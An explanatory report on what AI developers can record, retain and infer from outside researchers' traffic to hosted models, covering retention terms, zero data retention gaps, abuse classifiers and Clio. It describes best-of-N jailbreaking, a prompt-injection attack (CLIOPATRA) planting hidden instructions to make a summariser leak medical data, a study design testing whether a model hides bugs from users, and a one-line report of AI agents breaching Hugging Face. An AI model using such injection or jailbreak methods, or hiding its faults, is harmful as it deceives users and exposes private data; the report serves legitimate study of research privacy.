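# What AI developers can see of outside researchers' work on their hosted models

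## How outside researchers reach a developer's models

Many of the most capable AI models are proprietary. The company that trains such a model, called its developer, keeps it on its own servers and lets others use it over the internet, usually for a fee. Researchers at universities, nonprofit laboratories and government institutes study these models to learn what they can do, how they fail and whether the developer's claims about them are true. They do this by sending text to the developer's servers and reading the model's responses.

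Outside researchers use a proprietary model on servers that the developer controls, an arrangement called hosted access. The developer therefore receives every request they send to the model and can record it. A team's research traffic consists of its requests, the model's replies, and the records that both create.

### Why the weights stay with the developer

A language model consists mostly of weights, the billions of numbers, set during training, that determine how it responds to an input. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run, alter and copy the model without further contact with the developer. Some developers publish their weights, and a researcher who runs one of these open-weight models on a university's own machines sends the developer nothing.

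Most of the reasons for keeping model weights secret are commercial. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, put the cost of training the most advanced commercial models in the tens of millions of dollars, which someone who stole the weights would not have to spend. They also cite developers and governments that consider securing weights important for national security and for preventing misuse. Anderljung, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs*, warned that wider access could let a model spread irreversibly.

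Developers withhold more than the weights. Before a model writes each word or piece of a word, it computes a probability for every candidate. Evaluators want these probabilities because they can use them to estimate how often the model would give a certain answer without asking it repeatedly. One reason for developers to withhold them is that an outsider can use them to work out a model's hidden dimension, a measure of its internal width, as Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed in 2024.

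Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, think developers could give outside evaluators much more access. They judge leaks by evaluators unlikely and point to safeguards that other industries already use, such as non-disclosure agreements, accounts that expire automatically and supervised reading rooms. Their main technical safeguard is structured access, an interface through which evaluators can use tools that need deeper access to a model, while the weights stay on the developer's servers. Bucknall and colleagues had already objected to proposals of this kind, because keeping the weights on the developer's servers protects the developer but also keeps the evaluator's work there.

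One paper uses set notation to describe the conflict between a model's owner and an outside evaluator. P_M is what the owner wants to hide from the evaluator, and R_E is what the evaluator needs from the owner. P_E is what the evaluator wants to hide from the owner, and R_M is what the owner needs from the evaluator. A mutual privacy problem exists when P_M ∩ R_E and P_E ∩ R_M are both non-empty, meaning each side needs something the other wants to hide. Hosted evaluation often meets this condition. The evaluator would learn more by looking inside the model, which the owner refuses to allow. The owner wants assurance that the evaluator is staying within agreed bounds, and the obvious way to get it is to watch the traffic, which contains the evaluator's test questions.

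### The public API and the credit programmes

The simplest way to reach a developer's model is through the public API (application programming interface), which lets a program on the researcher's computer send requests to the model and receive replies. According to Anthropic's help page *What is the External Researcher Access Program?* (16 March 2026), a researcher can open an account and start immediately without contacting the company. The developer operates the machine that runs the model, and the researcher or the university accepts the developer's standard terms when opening the account.

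Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, write that most third-party assessments rely on public information and on products that anyone can use. Researchers using these products see only the model's inputs and outputs, which evaluators call black-box access. Charnock and colleagues point out three drawbacks of this access for research: a commercial model's safeguards can hide its capabilities, rate limits can leave a sample too small for firm statistics, and the public is already using the model by the time researchers can test it.

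Developers subsidise some of this work. Anthropic gives approved applicants $1,000 in credits for research on AI safety and alignment (roughly, whether models pursue the aims their makers intend). OpenAI offers up to $1,000, valid for 12 months, on a programme page with an update notice from February 2025. The credits buy access to the same public models on the same developer-run servers, under the same usage policies. However, Anthropic asks applicants for details of their team and topic, and OpenAI's applicants must describe their research question and planned use, according to its *Researcher Access Program application*. The developer therefore has a description of the study before the first request arrives. It also knows who is asking, since OpenAI's undated *Researcher Access Program FAQ* ties the credits to one account and one institution and says they cannot be transferred when a researcher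 moves.

Under Anthropic's rules of March 2026, grant holders remain subject to its Usage Policy, and its Trust & Safety team intervenes when an organisation's prompts break the policy often enough to cross a threshold. Researchers who study jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model past its safeguards) can seek an exemption through an Anthropic employee they already work closely with, or apply to a separate bug bounty. OpenAI tells researchers who believe it suspended them by mistake to appeal.

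On 29 July, OpenAI's *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* (2026) promised 100,000 researchers free access so that they could use the models to do science. This giveaway is much larger than the credit programmes, which pay for research on the models themselves.

### Testing before release

A small number of organisations test models that the public cannot yet use. OpenAI has worked this way since GPT-4 and described the arrangements in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (November 2025). It gave outside teams early checkpoints, which are saved versions of a model still in development. Some teams received versions with fewer safeguards, or could read the model's chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning it writes before it answers. OpenAI also agreed, "where needed", to zero data retention, a promise not to store prompts and replies.

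The developer still operates the machine, but here the evaluator's organisation signs a contract with the developer, including a non-disclosure agreement. Brundage and colleagues describe such contracts as bespoke and rarely visible to the public, but OpenAI has published excerpts from its own. An evaluator may publish for non-commercial research, but only after OpenAI has reviewed the text and approved it in writing. OpenAI's confidential information includes the outputs of unreleased models and whatever the evaluator produced by using them. OpenAI says it reviews the text to check confidentiality and accuracy, and that no payment depends on an assessment's results. Under these terms, the developer still doesn't need to infer findings from the traffic, because the evaluator must hand over the manuscript.

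Charnock and colleagues report that Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, and the UK's AI Security Institute had access to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 for less than a week. Anthropic offers early access only through what it calls "a very limited number" of testing partnerships, which are separate from its credit programme.

### Sandboxes and embedded teams

Some studies require more than asking a model questions and reading its answers. In fine-tuning, the researcher supplies examples and the developer's system trains a modified copy of the model on them. In a code sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, the researcher's programs can run alongside the model without reaching anything else. The developer operates the machine in both cases. The researcher accepts the standard terms for public products and signs a special contract for other tools.

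The developer then receives the training examples or code as well as the prompts, and so holds more of the study. Bucknall and colleagues note that the "flexible query API" Andrew Trask and colleagues proposed in 2023, which would let auditors run varied tests on a private model, requires the model's owner to read and approve all the audit code. This kind of access is also not always available. In March 2026, Anthropic offered fine-tuning only as a preview through Amazon's Bedrock cloud service, not through its own API.

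In 2026 developers also let outside researchers work on their premises. In July, OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that measures how much AI systems can do on their own, and a researcher from another nonprofit then investigated on site at OpenAI for six days in all, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). By 16 October Anthropic had given six people from METR the same access as an employee, according to Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, which also quotes a security director's objection that six people cannot audit a frontier laboratory. On 16 November OpenAI announced a pilot with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research's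 *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes placing six people inside OpenAI for four months, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks on site. Depending on the evaluation, assessors can use model checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, among other things, according to OpenAI's description quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

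The independence of this arrangement is disputed. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Mother Jones reports that Apollo's terms let OpenAI withhold information on grounds of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, and choose which staff the assessors may speak to. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the pilot but judged that it fell short of Altman's pledge. He also quotes terms that favour the assessors. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unflattering, and Apollo may explain how a redaction affects its conclusions. Apollo's testing runs on tools and computing power that OpenAI provides, so embedding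 gives a team a better view of the developer but doesn't make the team's own work any less visible to the developer.

### Developer, researcher and broker

In all these arrangements, the developer owns and runs the model and sets the terms on which researchers, who may be doctoral students or contracted evaluators, can study it. The developer has the stronger bargaining position. Anderljung and colleagues observed in 2023 that whoever controls access can in effect veto the scrutiny, and Bucknall and colleagues add that a developer who dislikes an evaluator's conditions can decline the testing, since it is voluntary. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, advises that assessors should receive only the minimum information necessary and should prove that they can handle it securely. More than 100 people signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*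 (2026), an open letter of 18 September that calls for evaluators to keep full editorial control and to refuse payment that depends on their findings.

Researchers could reach a developer's models through a broker, an organisation that obtains access from developers and passes it on to researchers under its own rules. METR comes close to being one. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, participating developers gave it access to their most capable internal models and a good deal of non-public information. METR wrote each developer a private report, the developers approved what it could disclose, and it then published a joint account. But METR ran the evaluations itself and did not pass the access on to other researchers. The AI Evaluator Forum is further from being a broker, since its letter lets evaluators speak collectively but doesn't give them access to models.

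On a small scale, the organiser of a research programme can act as a broker. Anthropic advises programmes with many researchers to apply through a single account, and the organiser then shares out the credits and monitors their use. On a larger scale, Anderljung and colleagues suggested a research API managed by a third party such as the US National AI Research Resource. Bucknall and colleagues suggested a neutral intermediary with a full view of the evaluation, though they expect developers to resist giving up control. Whether a broker would shield researchers depends on what it passes on to the developer.

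### A study on the developer's servers

Suppose a university team wants to know whether a model conceals its own mistakes from users. One prompt might show the model a buggy program it has written, followed by the user asking whether the program is ready. The team writes 400 such prompts and keeps them as a private test set so that no developer can train a model on them. It has no special contract and uses the public API.

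The team sends each prompt 20 times because a model can answer the same question differently. If the model hides a certain mistake in one reply out of ten, the chance of missing the behaviour falls from 90% with one request to about 12% with 20 (0.9 to the power of 20). The 400 prompts therefore require 8,000 requests, and a $1,000 grant would cover 12.5 cents for each. The team sends the requests over days 1 to 21 and publishes on day 91.

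By the end of day 21, the developer's servers have received every prompt and produced every answer the paper will rely on, and the paper will not be public for another 70 days. What can the developer learn about the study from that traffic, given what it records, how long it keeps the records and who may read them? What could it do with that knowledge before day 91, such as fixing the fault, preparing a reply or training on the questions? Does the possibility of such a response lead researchers to soften their studies or choose other subjects? How could the work be kept confidential if the weights must stay with the developer?

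## What a developer can record, keep and read

The developer's data terms determine whether it still has the university team's 8,000 requests on day 22 or day 91, and which employees may open them in the meantime. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all changed parts of their terms in 2026, so a rule that applied in June may not have applied in November.

### Processing, storing, reading and using

A developer can process, store, read or use a prompt. It processes the prompt when its servers load the text into memory and run the model on it. Usually it also runs a classifier, an automated system that scores text for signs of misuse. It stores the prompt when it writes the text to a log or database that outlasts the reply. It reads the prompt when an employee opens it. It uses the prompt when it acts on it, for example by training a model on it, suspending the sender's account or fixing a fault that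 the prompt exposed.

On an ordinary API the developer has to process every prompt, but it can choose whether to store, read or use them, and developers make separate promises about each. If the developer promises only not to train on API data, it can still store one of the team's 400 prompts about buggy programs for a month, let an employee read it alongside the model's 20 answers, and ask its engineers why two of those answers hid the bug. If it promises only not to store the prompt, a classifier can still score the text before the reply goes out, and the developer can suspend the team's account because of the score. If it promises only that no employee will read the prompts, it can still keep all of them for years.

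OpenAI has not trained on API data by default since 1 March 2023, but as of 6 November 2026 it still logged API prompts for up to 30 days. It also had an arrangement called Private Retention, under which it stored a customer's prompts in encrypted logs and barred staff from reading them unless the law required it. Microsoft sells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service. As of July 2025, it could have a second AI model review suspicious Azure prompts without storing them in its abuse-monitoring system.

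meshintelligence, in *Who Reads Your Prompts*, a newsletter comparison of six providers from April 2026, treats training as the only permanent exposure, because nobody can take a prompt back out of a trained model. Someone worried about personal data might well rank the risks that way. A research team has a further worry, which is that its findings may get out before publication, and for that a single employee reading the logs in the wrong week is enough.

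### Default retention

As of 6 November 2026, OpenAI kept abuse-monitoring logs and application state for API customers. By default, it created abuse-monitoring logs for all API use. These could contain prompts, replies and data derived from them, such as classifier results. OpenAI kept the logs for up to 30 days, or longer if the law required it or if it was "reasonably necessary" to protect its services or anyone else from harm. Application state is the data a feature needs to store in order to work. How long OpenAI kept it depended on the endpoint, the address to which a program sends a particular type of request. The basic chat endpoint generally stored none, while the newer Responses endpoint stored each response for at least 30 days unless the researcher switched storage off.

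Customers can ask OpenAI for stricter terms. Under Modified Abuse Monitoring, OpenAI leaves prompts and replies out of its abuse logs, but features that store data still store it. Under zero data retention (ZDR), OpenAI also ignores any instruction to store a response. Both arrangements require OpenAI's approval, and it directs applicants to its sales team. The university team has an ordinary account, so the 30-day default applies to it.

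Anthropic has published two descriptions of its default data retention that don't quite match. *How long do you store my organization's data?*, as it stood in June 2026, says the company automatically deletes API prompts and replies within 30 days. *API and data retention*, its technical documentation as of 25 November 2026, says it does not retain prompts and replies by default, apart from those sent to a few of its most capable models. Anthropic may have changed its practice between the two, but the November documentation still refers readers to the commercial policy for standard retention, and it labels the account setting that replaces zero data retention (ZDR) "Standard data retention (30-day retention)". A team planning a study is safer assuming 30 days.

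Google's default retention period was longer, at 55 days for prompts, any context sent with them and replies. Google's *Abuse monitoring*, last updated on 28 April 2026, describes this policy for the Gemini Developer API, the company's direct route to its Gemini models. Authorised employees could assess material that Google's safety filters had flagged. Google limited the use of these logs to enforcing its policies, which includes training the models it uses for enforcement.

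According to Google's *Data logging and sharing*, Gemini projects created on or after 26 October 2026 log the main type of API call by default. These logs are private to the customer's project and separate from the abuse-monitoring logs. The customer can turn logging off or choose to share the logs with Google to help improve its models.

### Anthropic's rule for Covered Models

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic put Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 into a new category, Covered Models, for systems that "create elevated risk if misused". The two share an underlying model, but Fable 5 has additional safeguards and was generally available, while only approved partners could use Mythos 5. According to the first version of Anthropic's *Covered Models*, the company would keep all prompts and replies for at least 30 days, and customers could not have zero data retention (ZDR) in any workspace with access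 to these models. Anthropic extended the list to versions 5.1 on 31 August and 5.2 on 9 November.

Anthropic's reason was that some attacks are visible only across many requests. Its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (as of 23 October 2026) gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping that one will get past the safeguards. A classifier that checks one prompt at a time can miss this.

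According to the same article, no employee can read the stored text by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open a conversation through a controlled process, for instance after an automated system has flagged it, and a tamper-proof log records each time they do. Anthropic also told customers without ZDR that the rule changed nothing for them. This suggests it was already keeping their prompts, and is another reason to believe the 30-day figure for ordinary accounts.

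Businesses resisted the rule. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted it with OpenAI's announcement of 19 August that it was testing Private Safety Processing, a method of looking for misuse across requests while preserving ZDR. In early September, CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reported that Anthropic had dropped the rule after banks, healthcare providers and law firms could not adopt the models and Microsoft restricted its own internal use.

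According to Anthropic's *Covered Models* as of 24 November, the 30-day retention rule remained the default. Eligible customers could use the Fable models with zero data retention (ZDR) for a limited time, as an interim step before Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which lets customers keep the monitoring data in their own cloud storage. The offer excluded Mythos and covered only customers' "own internal business applications". Anthropic did not say whether a university's study of the model would count as one.

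### Reaching the model through a cloud company

Researchers can also use many proprietary models through Amazon's Bedrock, Google Cloud or Microsoft's Azure. In April 2026 meshintelligence judged this the most private hosted route, because the cloud company runs its own copy of the weights and the model's developer never sees the prompt. The cloud company, rather than the developer, then holds the logs and can open them.

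The Covered Models rule weakened that protection. According to the June 2026 version of *Data retention* from AWS, Amazon's cloud business, Bedrock customers could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5 only if they chose the "provider_data_share" setting. Under that setting, AWS shared their prompts and replies with Anthropic for up to 30 days. For older models such as Claude Opus 4.8, AWS kept any retained data itself. By July, however, Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* described the data retained from the newer models as staying in AWS.

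Google's terms show the same discrepancy. As of 23 November, Google Cloud required customers of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to enable data sharing with Anthropic for abuse monitoring. Two days later, Anthropic's documentation still described the retained data as staying in the cloud provider's environment. Both statements could be true. Google's terms allow "model providers" to run automated tools over the logs, so the records might stay on Google's machines while Anthropic's software examines them. The location of the logs therefore doesn't show whether the developer can learn from them.

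Google Cloud also logged more by November than it had in the summer. For most of its own models, it stored prompts only when a classifier flagged something suspicious, kept them for up to 90 days, and exempted customers with a negotiated master agreement. For models it classes as "Advanced AI", it logged every prompt and reply and kept the logs for up to 30 days. In August, Google Cloud's *Abuse monitoring* listed only Claude models in that class. By 23 November, Google Cloud had added OpenAI's Astra, Sol, Terra and Luna models. It also reserved the right to log prompts and replies for a version of its own Gemini 4 Argon with looser limits on cybersecurity work, and to keep them for up to 30 days, though it stored those logs inside the customer's environment.

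Microsoft's position is harder to establish. As of July 2025, it allowed authorised employees to read flagged Azure prompts from secured workstations, with a manager's approval. It dropped this human review for customers it had approved for modified monitoring. meshintelligence noted in April 2026 that an October 2025 rewrite of Microsoft's documentation had removed the 30-day storage figure usually quoted for Azure.

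A developer may still process researchers' data when they buy its model through a cloud company. As of 25 November 2026, Anthropic itself processed the data of customers who used Claude in Microsoft's Foundry or through Claude Platform on AWS, while AWS processed the data of those who used it on Amazon Bedrock. Google Cloud offered one version that Anthropic managed and another that Google managed. Researchers who want the cloud company to hold the records need to check which product they have bought.

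### Gaps in zero data retention

Zero data retention (ZDR) suits requests whose data a developer can discard after answering. It doesn't cover stateful features, which need to store a job, a file or a conversation between requests. As of 6 November 2026, OpenAI listed its file, batch, evaluation and fine-tuning endpoints as ineligible and kept the data stored there until the customer deleted it.

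A team testing a model is likely to want the batch endpoint, which accepts thousands of requests as one job, and the evaluation endpoint, which runs a model against a set of test questions. But if a team with ZDR uploads its 400 prompts as a file, the whole private test set stays on OpenAI's servers until someone deletes it. It is safer to send each request separately through a ZDR-eligible endpoint and keep the question file and the scores on the team's own machines.

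Anthropic's terms of 25 November 2026 have similar gaps. Anthropic kept batches for 29 days, files until they expired or the customer deleted them, and data from its code sandbox for up to 30 days. Its API doesn't block customers with zero data retention (ZDR) from using these features, and Anthropic calls doing so "a choice to step outside your ZDR arrangement". According to Google's *Zero data retention in the Gemini Developer API*, last updated on 28 May 2026, customers who let Gemini consult Google Search cannot prevent Google from storing the prompts and replies for 30 days.

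As of 25 November 2026, Anthropic could keep prompts and replies for up to two years if its automated safety systems flagged a chat or session, even if the customer had ZDR. Its June 2026 commercial policy set the same limit and allowed it to keep the classifier's scores for flagged chats for up to seven years.

This matters most to researchers who do red-teaming, which means deliberately attacking a model to find its weaknesses. Their prompts look like misuse because they imitate it. According to Microsoft's description of its Azure system, as of July 2025, classifiers rate the severity of each prompt and reply. A second stage then considers how often harmful content appears and whether the behaviour seems intentional. It gives recurring jailbreak attempts a higher score, and a careful jailbreak study consists of such attempts. Being a researcher doesn't necessarily help, since OpenAI's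 *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) lists people who "disguise threats as routine research" among the risks that its monitoring should catch. As a result, a study of spelling mistakes may leave no record after a month, while a study of whether the model will help build a weapon could stay on file for years.

OpenAI can also withdraw ZDR. Its Safety Retention clause, in force on 6 November 2026, let it do this for particular models and a particular customer if this was "reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risk activity". It had to notify the customer in writing first. It could then store any of that customer's content that its classifiers marked as a possible violation, and its staff could read it. The rest of the customer's traffic stayed under the old terms.

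The clause is narrow and does not single out researchers. But it qualifies OpenAI's assurance to ZDR customers on 19 August that its staff could not review their content, apart from images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material, which the law requires it to report. The assurance remains literally true because a customer placed under Safety Retention for a model no longer has ZDR for that model. A red-teaming group could be placed under Safety Retention halfway through a study.

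ZDR generally doesn't cover metadata either. OpenAI's promise applies to "customer content", which its terms of 6 November 2026 separate from "system data", such as account information, usage statistics and billing records. System data also includes the schema for structured output, a template that a researcher sends to get every reply in the same form. If the university team's template had a field called "admits_bug", that name would count as system data, even though it would reveal much of the study's purpose.

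As of 2 November 2026, Anthropic still kept its safety classifiers' results for customers with zero data retention (ZDR), to enforce its usage policy. Google protected metadata more. Under its terms of 28 May 2026, it removed network addresses and account identifiers, as well as prompts and replies, before writing the abuse-monitoring log of a project with ZDR.

### The 2025 preservation order

A court can override a deletion schedule. In May 2025, a US federal magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to preserve data it would otherwise have deleted, in the New York Times' copyright lawsuit against the company. According to meshintelligence, the order covered all consumer chats, including those users had deleted, and the API outputs of customers without zero data retention (ZDR). It exempted ZDR customers, the Enterprise and Edu versions of ChatGPT, and users in the European Economic Area, Switzerland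 and the United Kingdom. OpenAI returned to its 30-day deletion schedule after 26 September 2025.

If the university team had been in the United States and had begun its study on OpenAI's public API on 1 June 2025, OpenAI would normally have deleted the last replies by 21 July, day 51 of the study. Because of the order, all 8,000 replies would still have been on file when the paper came out on 30 August, and for nearly four weeks after that.

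The order required OpenAI to store the data but didn't authorise employees to study it or train on it. About 20 million of the preserved logs were, however, due to go to the plaintiffs, with identifying details removed and under a protective order that restricts their use. meshintelligence warns that API prompts may be in that sample, but this is uncertain because the Bloomberg Law headline it cites refers only to ChatGPT logs. ZDR protected customers better than any deletion schedule could, since OpenAI had no stored text from them to preserve.

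### The 8,000 requests under these terms

Suppose the developer deletes each request exactly 30 days after receiving it, the longest that OpenAI's default normally allowed in November 2026. The team sends about 381 requests a day for 21 days. The developer has all 8,000 on file from the end of day 21 through day 30, and starts deleting them on day 31. It still has about 3,800 on day 41. It deletes the last on day 51, so it has none of them for the 40 days before publication.

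The order in which the team sends its prompts also affects how long the developer holds the complete test set. If the team finishes all 20 repeats of one prompt before starting the next, the developer begins to lose whole questions on day 31. If the team runs through all 400 prompts about once a day, the final pass alone contains the complete test set and stays on file until day 50. With Google's 55-day period (April 2026), the developer would hold every request until day 55 and delete the last on day 76, still 15 days before publication.

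Suppose that classifiers flag 5% of the requests, a high rate for questions about buggy programs but possibly a low one for a jailbreak study. The developer sets aside 400 requests, and under Anthropic's terms (June and November 2026) it could keep them for up to two years. It could therefore hold the last of them until around day 751, well over a year and a half after the paper appeared.

The number of test questions in those 400 requests depends on how the flags are distributed. If the classifier flags the same 20 prompts on every repeat, the developer keeps only those 20 questions. If each request has an independent 5% chance of being flagged, a prompt repeated 20 times has a 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, chance of at least one flag, and the developer keeps about 257 of the 400 questions. Classifiers respond to content, so the real number would probably be closer to 20. But the model's replies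 vary between repeats, and an unusual reply can trigger a flag on a prompt whose other 19 repeats passed.

With ZDR and no flags, the developer has none of the text on day 22. It can still have the account name, the billing records and the usage figures for three weeks of steady traffic. Anthropic would also have the classifier results and, if the 5% had been flagged, the same 400 requests for the same two years. OpenAI would not have the text of those requests unless Safety Retention applied. If the team had sent everything through the batch endpoint, both companies would have stored the jobs despite ZDR. Anthropic would have kept the last of them until day 50, and OpenAI would have kept them until the team deleted them.

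The terms of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google compare as follows, with the date on which each was in force.

| Data | Default | Under ZDR | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts and replies, most models | OpenAI: up to 30 days (6 Nov 2026). Anthropic: deletion within 30 days (June 2026). Google: 55 days (28 Apr 2026) | No storage after the reply | Flags, court orders, and images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material |
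| Prompts and replies, Covered Models | Anthropic: at least 30 days (24 Nov 2026) | Unavailable by default | Temporary ZDR on Fable models for eligible customers |
| Flagged content | Anthropic: up to 2 years (June 2026). OpenAI: may exceed 30 days to prevent harm (6 Nov 2026) | Anthropic: up to 2 years (25 Nov 2026) | OpenAI: storage and staff review under Safety Retention (6 Nov 2026) |
| Files and batches | OpenAI: until the customer deletes them (6 Nov 2026). Anthropic: 29 days for batches, until deletion or expiry for files (25 Nov 2026) | Same as the default | None that shorten storage automatically, except a file expiry date set by the customer |
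| Classifier results | Anthropic: scores up to 7 years for flagged chats (June 2026) | Anthropic: still retained (2 Nov 2026) | Google: no identifiable user data in ZDR logs (28 May 2026) |
| Metadata | OpenAI: stored as system data (6 Nov 2026) | Generally outside ZDR | Google: removes network addresses and account identifiers before logging (28 May 2026) |

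## What research traffic reveals about a study

A developer that still has the university team's requests can reconstruct most of the study from them weeks before the paper appears. With only the metadata, it can reconstruct less, though probably more than the team expects.

### Reading the content

A model that doesn't mention a bug may be hiding it or may have missed it. To find out which, the team could arrange its 400 prompts in 200 pairs. Both prompts in a pair show the model the same buggy program, but one user asks whether the program is ready and the other asks for a list of its faults. If the model lists the bug for the second user but tells the first that the program is ready, it can find the bug and left it out of its answer to the first user.

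An employee who opened a single pair of prompts could guess the hypothesis. Both prompts contain the same buggy program and differ only in the user's question, so the question must be what the team is varying. The order of the requests determines how soon the developer receives the prompts. If the team finishes each prompt's repeats before starting the next, the developer has about 19 prompts by the end of day 1, which is enough to guess the hypothesis, but doesn't have the whole test set until day 21. If the team sends all 400 prompts once before repeating any, the developer has the whole set early on day 2.

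The method is just as easy to infer. The developer can get the sample size from the 20 identical copies of each prompt and identify the control from the pairs. Most teams also test their prompts before the main run, so the developer would see which wordings they dropped, which the paper may never mention.

The replies are the study's data. Suppose the model names the bug in 90% of its 4,000 replies to the direct question, but in only 75% of its 4,000 replies to the user who asks whether the program is ready. The developer could have another model grade all 8,000 replies and find this gap before the team finishes its own analysis. The developer's figures might differ from the published ones if it doesn't have the team's scoring rules. But researchers often use a model as the grader, and if this team picks one from the same developer, it sends the scoring rules with every reply to be graded,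 and the developer has the scores too.

The publication date is harder to infer. The requests stop on day 21, which suggests that data collection has ended, but a paper can follow within two weeks or after a year. Later traffic may narrow the range. A small rerun on a newer model could mean that the team is answering reviewers. The developer also can't see results from other companies' models or how the team will present its findings. If the model is honest about its bugs, the paper may not be critical.

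### Reading the metadata

With zero data retention (ZDR) and no flags, the developer has only metadata. Developers charge by the length of prompts and replies, so they have to count both. If the developer keeps these counts for each request, along with the time and the account, it can still see much of the method. The same input length recurs 20 times, so the developer can infer 20 repeats. The number of prompts is less certain because some will be the same length. If the 400 prompts were spread evenly over 1,200 possible lengths, the developer would see about 340 distinct ones. The steady daily volume suggests that a script is sending the requests, and the developer can see when the run ends as easily as before.

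A study's hypothesis is mostly hidden from the developer, but the account name may lead to a research group whose earlier papers are public, and a field name in a reply template could reveal the subject. The length of the replies may also reveal the result. A reply that explains a bug is probably longer than one that tells the user to go ahead, so a developer that already suspected the subject could estimate how often the model admitted to the bug.

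The sizes and timings of encrypted messages can reveal a conversation's topic. In *Whisper Leak*, the Microsoft researchers McDonald and Bar Or (2025) studied what an observer, such as an internet provider, could learn from encrypted traffic between a user and a model. Many services send a reply in pieces as the model writes it, and encryption hides the words but not the size and timing of each piece. The researchers sent 28 models 100 differently worded questions about whether money laundering is legal, repeating each 100 times, along with 11,716 unrelated questions. They trained classifiers to pick out the money-laundering questions from sizes and timings alone. For 17 of the models, they projected that an observer could find 5–20% of the money-laundering conversations with no false alarms, even if there were 10,000 other conversations for each one.

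The data are too limited to justify that much confidence in the projection. Each model was tested on at most 11,716 unrelated questions, so even with no false alarms, the true rate could still be about 1 in 3,900. With 10,000 unrelated questions for every real target, that rate would produce two or three false alarms per target. The observer also had to choose the topic in advance and collect thousands of examples of it. Still, the experiment shows that some trace of the topic can remain after the text is deleted. A developer that kept the timings could attempt the same inference, and it would also know whose account it was.

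### Grouping conversations at scale

Employees won't read millions of conversations to find one study, but *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes how Anthropic uses its own models to analyze them. A small model writes a short summary of each conversation, for example of the task the user wants done. A second program turns each summary into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and a standard algorithm groups summaries whose numbers are close together. A larger model then gives each group a title and description, and sorts the groups into broader categories that staff can browse. In a test on 19,476 synthetic chats, the system put 94% in the right broad category.

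Clio is also cheap. The researchers estimated a cost of $48.81 for 100,000 conversations, so the team's 8,000 requests would cost about $4 if they were similar in length. Clio groups conversations by meaning, so rewording the prompts wouldn't separate the team's requests. The researchers report that it caught abuse that simple text matching would have missed.

When Anthropic uses Clio for research, it protects the people in the data by instructing the models to leave out private information, discarding groups that come from too few accounts, and having another model check the descriptions. The university team's prompts all come from one account, so Clio would discard a group that contained only them. According to Anthropic's undated help page *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data*, Clio never analyses a particular individual's or customer's behaviour when used for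 research.

In safety investigations, Tamkin and colleagues explain, Anthropic drops the minimum group size and the final check, and a small number of authorised staff can trace results back to individual accounts. As of December 2024, Anthropic also ran these investigations on part of its API traffic, though it left out some accounts, including those of trusted organisations with ZDR. Such an investigation could pick out a single research team, but the published cases concern spam, sexually explicit role-play and the resale of access to Claude, and none involves a researcher.

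Clio, which Anthropic now calls Anthropic Insights, cannot establish why someone sends a request, as its designers acknowledge. A group titled "Test whether an AI admits faults in its own code" could come from critics, a rival's engineers or a customer choosing a product. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns that the system's group descriptions sometimes overstate safety problems, partly because its instructions slightly favour groups that clearly describe harm. A jailbreak study might therefore look like an attack. *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) says that Anthropic routinely passes aggregated data on policy violations found this way to its Safeguards team.

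### Whether the summaries keep secrets

Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026), in *CLIOPATRA*, tested Clio's privacy protections against an attacker outside the company who can read the published group descriptions. They ran their own copy of the system on 1,000 real chats from a public dataset, plus synthetic medical chats as targets. To learn a patient's disease, the attacker, who knows the patient's age, sex and one symptom, plants 49 chats that mention these details, so that Clio groups them with the patient's chat and the group reaches the minimum size of 50. The planted chats also contain hidden instructions telling the summarising model to name the disease.

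In the headline result, the attack extracted the medical history from up to 65% of the target chats with nearly 100% precision, but Clio was running on Alibaba's Qwen models. With Anthropic's Claude models, the attacker named the right disease in 34–39% of cases, compared with 22% for guessing from the age, sex and symptom alone. An attacker who answered only when sure identified 17% of the diseases and made no mistakes. That share fell to 2%, again without mistakes, when the researchers raised the number of chats to 100,000 and gave the attacker five symptoms. Clio's automatic privacy check flagged none of the 163 groups that leaked a disease.

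Anthropic considers such an attack possible but far too difficult for the reward, because the attacker would have to plant chats before knowing a study's dates or questions, and those chats would then have to be selected in random sampling. In the company's pilot with outside research groups, privacy specialists at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the results and failed. That doesn't settle the matter, since they assumed an attacker who works only from what Anthropic publishes. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the outside researchers, or people they know, could learn enough about a study to plant chats at the right time. Anthropic's argument is stronger for strangers than for these insiders.

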